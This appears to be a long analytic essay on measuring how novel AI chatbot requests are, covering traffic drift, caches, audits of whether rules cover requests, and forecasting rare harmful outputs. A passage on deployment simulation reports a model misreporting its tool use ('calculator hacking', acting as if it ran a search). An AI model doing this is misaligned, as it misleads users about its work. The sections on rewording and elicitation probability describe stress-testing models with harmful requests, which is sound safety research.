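Traffic can also change and then change back. Anthropic's June 2026 report could show this because it used continuous sampling, whereas each earlier edition used seven days of data. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and people asked for sleep advice most often at around 5 a.m. On Claude Code, the shares of backend architecture and API debugging fell the most at weekends, while those of gaming and AI agent design were among the ones that rose the most.

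A sample from Monday to Friday would therefore understate personal use. A full week corrects for this, and would put personal use at about 39% if every day had the same amount of traffic. But a one-week sample still misses changes during the rest of the year. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax-related clusters were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about that high on April 15 and dropped sharply on April 16.

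Suppose that tax questions make up 0.5% of conversations on an average day in May and 4% on April 14. A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 50 tax questions if it came from May and about 400 if it came from April 14. The 400 will probably include some unusual ones, such as how to file a return for a parent who died in January, that the May sample is likely to miss. An analyst with only the May sample would see these as new the following April, even though a full year of data might already include them from the previous deadline.

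The novelty rate from a one-week sample estimates the rate for that week, and its margin of error doesn't include differences between weeks. For the sample of 10,000 requests in the earlier sections, that margin was about one percentage point. If the analyst drew samples in ten different weeks and the rates ranged from 15% to 22%, that range would be a much better guide to the following week's rate than any single margin. Samples from ten consecutive weeks would still miss a yearly event that fell outside them.

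### What caches show about repetition

Tests of semantic caches, which reuse stored answers, also give evidence of how often requests repeat. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested several caches on 120,000 web searches from a public log. The benchmark groups paraphrased searches that can share an answer. Of all the searches, 30% were alone in their group. In groups of 20 or more, a cache could in principle have reused an earlier answer for 96% of the searches.

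By the Good-Turing estimate, the next search drawn from the same data has about a 30% chance of belonging to a new class. The figure would probably be higher with stricter classes, because human reviewers accepted fewer of the matches than the benchmark did. The searches came in random order, so the 30% doesn't account for changes in what people search for over time. People may well repeat themselves less in long chatbot messages than in searches of a few words.

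The same study includes prompts from Arena, but these can't show how often Arena's users repeat themselves, because the benchmark adds paraphrases written by a language model. A simple cache that reused answers at a similarity of 0.97 or more handled 66% of the Arena prompts that way, but only 23% of the web searches.

A cache hit is a stricter test than a shared topic, because the stored answer has to be right for the new question. Requests to sort a list in ascending and in descending order share a topic, but the answer to one is wrong for the other. Two people who ask for a better cover letter need different letters. Even identical questions can need different answers, such as a request for a share price made in the morning and again in the afternoon.

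Hit rates can therefore be low on traffic that repeats a lot. When Cui and colleagues limited wrong answers to 1% of searches, their own cache reused an answer for 6.9% of searches, although 70% had at least one paraphrase in the data. Not all of that 70% could have been hits, since the first search in each class has no stored answer to reuse, but most of the gap comes from the strict limit on wrong answers. The 93% of searches that missed the cache therefore can't be counted as new kinds of request.

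Wang and colleagues, whose assumed exponent of 1.2 came up in the section on power laws, give hit rates for seven categories:

| Category | Share of traffic | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code generation | 35% | 55% |
| API documentation | 25% | 45% |
| Conversational chat | 15% | 12% |
| Financial data | 10% | 8% |
| Legal queries | 8% | 10% |
| Medical queries | 4% | 6% |
| Specialised domains | 3% | 7% |

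Weighted by traffic, these rates average 34%. The pattern is believable, because many programmers run into the same error messages and financial answers go out of date quickly. But the numbers do not seem to be measurements. The table's title places them in a "production LLM serving system", while in the text Wang and colleagues call the workload "representative" and put it at 100,000 queries an hour. They don't name the system, give dates, or explain how anyone sorted the queries or checked the hits. The paper contains no experiment, and they describe their estimates of reduced traffic as theoretical projections that still need testing on real workloads. The table is best read as an illustration, not as evidence that 55% of coding requests are repeats.

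An older caching study measured the effect of drift with a method that also applies to requests to language models. In *Temporal Locality in Today's Content Caching* (2013), Traverso, Giaccone and colleagues recorded 1.7 million requests for YouTube videos from Italian households over 35 days. They then shuffled the order of the requests, which kept each video's total the same but removed any trace of videos becoming popular and fading. To reach the same hit rate, a cache needed 2 to 10 times as much space for the shuffled requests as for the real ones.

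Traverso and colleagues also cut the record into slices and shuffled only within each slice. Shorter slices gave results closer to those for the real order, and with slices of a few hours the results were nearly the same. Shuffling within a slice has little effect on the results if popularity hardly changes during it, so this test gives a rough time scale for the drift.

### A backtest for drift

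Shuffling can also show how much of a service's novelty comes from drift. The analyst uses the earlier weeks of a record to predict how many new requests will arrive the next week, counts how many did, and repeats both steps with the dates shuffled.

1. **Fix the matching rule.** The embedding model and the threshold must stay the same throughout. If one user sent the same kind of request several times, keep only the first.
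2. **Predict.** Compute f1/n from all the weeks before the test week, and multiply it by the number of requests in the test week.
3. **Count.** Find the requests in the test week that match nothing in the earlier weeks. Matches within the test week don't matter here.
4. **Shuffle.** Reassign the dates at random among all requests up to the end of the test week, and repeat the prediction and the count. Do this about 1,000 times and average the counts.
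5. **Subtract.** The real count minus the shuffled average is the excess due to drift.
6. **Move on a week** and start again, with the old test week now among the earlier ones.

In this invented example, a service receives 10,000 requests a week, and the analyst tests the last three weeks of a ten-week record.

| Test week | Predicted new requests | New requests that arrived | Average with shuffled dates | Excess |
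| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1,260 | 1,410 | 1,270 | 140 |
| 9 | 1,240 | 1,360 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 10 | 1,220 | 1,650 | 1,260 | 390 |

About 95% of the shuffled counts fall within 65 of their average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the excess in any of the three weeks. In week 10, 16.5% of requests were new, with 12.6 percentage points due to rare kinds of request and 3.9 due to drift. In weeks 8 and 9, drift added little more than one point, so most of the new requests would have appeared even if people's interests had stayed the same.

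The excess slightly understates the drift because shuffling spreads the new kinds of request from week 10 over the whole record. This raises the shuffled average for week 10 to 1,260, compared with the 1,220 predicted from the earlier weeks alone.

Repeats by one user would distort the result in the other direction. If someone sends the same odd request four times in week 10, none of the four has a match in the earlier weeks. After shuffling, at least one of them usually lands in an earlier week, so the others have a match. The real count of unmatched requests then exceeds the shuffled count without any broader change in traffic. The first step removes such repeats to prevent this.

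Ecologists use the same kind of test. *Stochasticity constrained by deterministic effects of diet and age drive rumen microbiome*, a study of microbes in the stomachs of cattle, counted the new species that arrived in each period and compared the trend with that in 1,000 random shuffles of the periods. Arrivals declined with a slope of −74 in the real order and an average of −134 in the shuffled ones, so new species kept appearing for longer than they would have if the community had stayed the same.

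An excess of 390 requests could come from 390 new kinds of request or from a single news story that 390 people asked about. Counting the new categories as well as the new requests tells these apart. The excess can also be negative. In the week of the "strawberry" questions, Arena's traffic shifted abruptly towards a question that people had asked before, so the share of new prompts fell. An analyst can catch such changes by tracking the shares of the common categories alongside the backtest.

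## Moving from unseen requests to uncovered situations

A steady flow of new kinds of request seems to support the claim that rules and training examples cannot cover every situation, and that a model therefore needs values or judgement that carry over to the uncovered ones.

Askell and colleagues make a similar argument in Claude's constitution, but they don't base their preference for judgement on traffic statistics. They argue that a highly capable model can use judgement as an experienced professional does, and that unexplained rules can generalise badly. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping. They also say that safety, ethics and helpfulness don't conflict in the vast majority of Claude's interactions, which are everyday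 tasks.

A heavy tail is evidence of uncovered situations only if existing rules and examples usually fail to settle new kinds of requests. Traffic statistics can't show this, because counting singletons compares requests with each other and not with the rules. One rule can cover any number of kinds of requests. For example, OpenAI's rule against lying applies to every topic, and its defaults specify what a model should do when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference.

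The conclusion about judgement also assumes that trained judgement works better than trained rules on rare requests. Both come from the same finite training. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. That could happen to a model's values as easily as to its rule-following.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, defends explicit rules in a personal essay, *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026). He agrees that character and values matter for generalising to novel situations. But he thinks Askell and colleagues overlook one of the main reasons to have rules, which is that people can debate them, decide on them and then all follow them, even those who disagree. When a model faces a situation that nobody envisioned, he wants it to interpret the existing rules with common sense, as a human judge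 would, rather than make up its own. He also points out that human laws have grown more numerous over time. On his view, a request that no rule covers should be handled by interpreting the existing rules and perhaps adding a new one, so even a very heavy tail wouldn't be a reason to give up on rules.

Both sides accept that uncovered situations exist, but the novelty rate is a poor indicator of how often they occur.

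### New topics under old rules, old topics under none

Suppose someone asks for a recipe for a regional dish that no earlier request has mentioned. Like the birthday poem in the first section, this request is new but covered. The model should give the recipe and be honest about anything it isn't sure of. A thousand such requests, each for a different dish, would add a thousand singletons but no uncovered situations.

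A very common kind of request can hide an unsettled conflict. Many people ask for help with an email to customers about a late delivery. If one of them wants the email to blame the weather for the company's own mistake, the model has to weigh the user's instructions against the customers' interests. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a user who is about to present to the board wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, without any caveats.

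Zhang and colleagues produced such conflicts on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. Twelve models then answered the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

The study also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document of principles and rules. All five failed the check in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least with each other, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues trace some of these failures to contradictions in the document. For example, when someone who may be a researcher asks for potentially dangerous information, refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, and answering breaks a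 safety principle.

Conflicts like these can arise without a heavy tail of topics. The 3,307 values form almost 5.5 million pairs, so a set of principles could leave many conflicts unsettled even if people only asked about ten subjects. The study doesn't measure how often real users run into these conflicts, because the models wrote the requests specifically to force them.

Sorting requests by embedding doesn't find uncovered situations, because how the model should respond can depend on something that isn't in the text. Two people may ask for the same paragraph about cloud costs, one working from a supplier's signed quote and the other from a guess. Questions about beekeeping and tax, on the other hand, look unrelated but may fall under the same rule.

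### Blind-spot mass

A category may also be a problem if it has appeared only two or three times, since a model may need more examples than that. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a measure that includes such categories:

B(τ) = Σ P(x) × 1{N(x) < τ}

Here P(x) is category x's share of the traffic, N(x) is the number of times x appears in the sample, and the last factor is 1 if N(x) is below the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. With τ = 1, the blind-spot mass is the novelty rate. With τ = 5, it also includes the traffic in categories seen one to four times.

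Pal and colleagues used data from wearable motion sensors, not language models. The data included a public set of 1,533 five-second windows from two people. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose as the categories became finer.

Their main result is a blind-spot mass of 94.9% at τ = 5. They measured it on another set of 1,674 windows, collected with an industry partner, after dividing tilt and intensity even more finely. They got the same figure when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They conclude that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use, whatever the field.

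The agreement is much less impressive given the sample sizes. Pal and colleagues estimated P(x) as the category's share of the sample, so each category below the threshold adds at most four windows or admissions. This sets a maximum result for a given number of categories, and a minimum number of categories needed to produce 94.9%.

| Data | Categories | Blind-spot mass at τ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
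| 1,533 windows, by activity | 14 | at most 3.4% |
| The same, with tilt | 44 | at most 11% |
| The same, with tilt and intensity | 78 | at most 20% |
| 1,674 windows, by activity | 12 | at most 2.6% |
| The same, finest division | about 400 or more | 94.9% |
| 275 admissions, by diagnosis | 67 or more | 94.9% |

The same 1,674 windows can give a figure of less than 3% or about 95%, depending on how finely the analyst divides them. In the hospital data, a diagnosis needs five of the 275 admissions, or almost 2%, to reach the threshold, and at most two diagnoses reached it. The hospital and sensor figures are both near 95% because both samples are small for the number of categories, so we can learn little from the match about hospitals or wearable devices. The admissions are a demonstration subset of a larger database, and the same calculation on the full database would probably give a much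 lower figure.

Using each category's share of the sample as P(x) causes another, smaller error. A category missing from the sample has a share of zero, so the estimated blind-spot mass at τ = 1 is always 0%, however many categories are missing. Good-Turing reasoning corrects this by also counting the categories seen exactly τ times. For the earlier sample of 10,000 requests, the blind-spot mass at τ = 5 is 40.1% without the correction and 44.4% with it. The 95% figure is therefore probably slightly too low for the categories that Pal and colleagues chose.

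A high blind-spot mass also doesn't mean that a model performs badly. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported categories + B × accuracy on the rest

Pal and colleagues describe this as a ceiling on accuracy, but it limits accuracy only if the model does badly on unsupported categories. With B at 95%, a model that is right 99% of the time on supported categories and 98% of the time on the others is right about 99% of the time overall. Pal and colleagues also suggest making a system treat different conditions alike, for instance by correcting for walking pace, so that it has fewer categories to learn. A general rule also reduces the number of categories of requests a model has to learn, since a model that never lies doesn't need separate examples of honesty about beekeeping and about tax.

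### A direct audit of coverage

The obvious alternative is to compare requests with the rules. An analyst could do it like this:

1. Fix the set of rules and examples that count, and the date of each document.
2. Draw requests at random from recent traffic, with their full context and including flagged conversations. Leave out any that the authors of the rules used while writing them.
3. Have graders decide, before they see any answer from the model, whether the documents settle how it should behave. They must cite the passage that settles it or name the passages that conflict.
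4. Report the share of uncovered requests with an interval.

OpenAI has a useful definition of "settle": a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rules. Graders can try this with each request.

If k of n requests are uncovered and p = k/n, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

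with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 60 uncovered requests in 1,000, it runs from about 4.7% to 7.6%. No assumption about the tail is necessary, and nobody has to sort the requests into categories. The requests do have to be independent, so the analyst should take only one from each user or widen the interval. The result also applies only to the period that the sample comes from.

The audit can test the argument from heavy tails if the analyst also marks which requests are of a new kind. In this invented result, 18% of the requests are new:

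| | Requests | Uncovered | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New kinds | 180 | 15 | 8.3% | 5.1% to 13.3% |
| Familiar kinds | 820 | 45 | 5.5% | 4.1% to 7.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 4.7% to 7.6% |

Three quarters of the 60 uncovered requests are of familiar kinds, and the rules cover 165 of the 180 requests of new kinds. Anyone who used the novelty rate to estimate how common uncovered situations are would have overestimated by a factor of three, and would have missed most of them by looking only among new kinds of request. The argument from heavy tails would have looked much stronger if 55 of the 60 had been of new kinds.

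New requests are uncovered 2.8 percentage points more often in this example, but the difference could be due to chance. Grading 1,000 requests of each type would reduce the margin of error on the difference to about 2.2 points. The analyst would then have to weight the two groups by 18% and 82% to get the overall share.

Graders should also record the stakes. Some of the 60 requests may raise only the question of how formal a toast should be, while others may involve a threat of violence. Askell and colleagues favour clear rules where mistakes are severe enough to make predictability critical, so a few uncovered requests with such high stakes could matter more than all the others.

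### When graders disagree

Deciding whether a rule settles a request takes judgement, and evidence suggests graders will often disagree. Zhang and colleagues had three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge whether 5,000 answers complied with the Model Spec. Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points on each figure, so the choice of grader matters far more than sample size.

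Any two graders agreed 72% of the time on average. Graders who flagged answers at random, at the same overall rate, would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

Zhang and colleagues call this moderate. The failure rate also depends on how an analyst combines the graders' verdicts. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of scenarios when a majority of graders had to flag an answer as a failure, and in 49.4% when one grader was enough.

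In one disagreement, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and the model declined. Gemini accepted the refusal because the Model Spec allows a model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude objected because the Model Spec also allows users to have their own text transformed. Rewriting text is one of the most common requests, but the rules didn't settle whether the model should comply with this one. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the principles rather than oversight.

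An audit should therefore use several graders, at least some of them human, and publish the share of requests that one, most and all of them call uncovered. It also helps to have a panel discuss a few hundred requests in detail and to treat its verdicts as the reference. The analyst can then correct for the graders' mistakes:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

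Suppose the graders detect 80% of the uncovered requests but also mark 3% of the settled ones as uncovered. If they mark 6% of all requests as uncovered, the true share is 3.9%, and almost half of the 60 requests marked uncovered are false alarms. The Wilson interval doesn't account for these grading errors, so reporting the interval alone overstates how certain the estimate is.

### Covered requests that still go wrong

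An audit of coverage doesn't measure how the model behaves. The model may handle an uncovered request well, or break a rule that plainly applies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Most providers have rules that cover these requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

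Rewording a request can also change the risk greatly. The model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings with essentially the same meaning. An embedding would probably put both versions in the same category, so even a category with many good training examples isn't necessarily safe.

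Researchers can measure how a model behaves on real traffic by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next answer. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

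Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. For that release, assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was better mainly where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

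Changes in what people asked for caused less error than one might expect. The largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is some evidence that drift between releases doesn't ruin such predictions, though Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a new model has very different capabilities.

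The main results are broken down by kind of misbehaviour, not by how common the request was, so they don't show whether models behave worse on rare requests. The same method could test this if the analyst marked each conversation as new or familiar before the replay. It would need a lot of data, because if 18% of conversations are new and a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000, a million conversations would contain only about 18 cases among the new ones. Outsiders could try it on WildChat, though replaying 100,000 of its conversations for each model gave an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

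### From zero cases to a billion requests

If an audit of 3,000 fresh requests finds none that are uncovered, the 95% upper limit on the uncovered share is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. On a service with a billion requests a day, that still allows up to a million uncovered requests a day. If the graders detect only half of the uncovered requests, the limit doubles. Even with perfect detection, graders would have to read three billion requests without finding an uncovered one to lower the limit to one request a day.

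Rare misbehaviour poses the same problem. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues write in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment because of the scale of use. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%.

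Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest queries in a small test to estimate how risky the worst queries in a much larger set will be. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. A query may have a one in 10,000 probability of causing a failure, which a single answer would almost never reveal.

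If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, the method assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, after taking logarithms. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this form. It means that each tenfold increase in n shrinks the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

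| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on queries that a language model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false confidence. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and those from a simpler method based on a lognormal distribution were too low 72% of the time.

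A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is far more informative than a count of zero. Most of the tests were limited because they measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular instruction for making chlorine gas, and a model can give the same instruction in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time. Angell and colleagues have since found a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition needs, which reduces the need to test a fixed sentence.

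The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and attackers who adapt to the model will violate that assumption. Someone also has to define the behaviour in advance, which is difficult for a situation that no rule anticipates.

Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because checking longer forecasts would have taken too much compute. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests requires forecasting six orders of magnitude ahead. They expect the method to extend that far, but small errors in the fitted line grow as it is extended. In the example above, the forecast for the riskiest query in a billion is 45%. It would be 9% if the logarithm shrank by a fifth instead of a third with each tenfold increase in queries.
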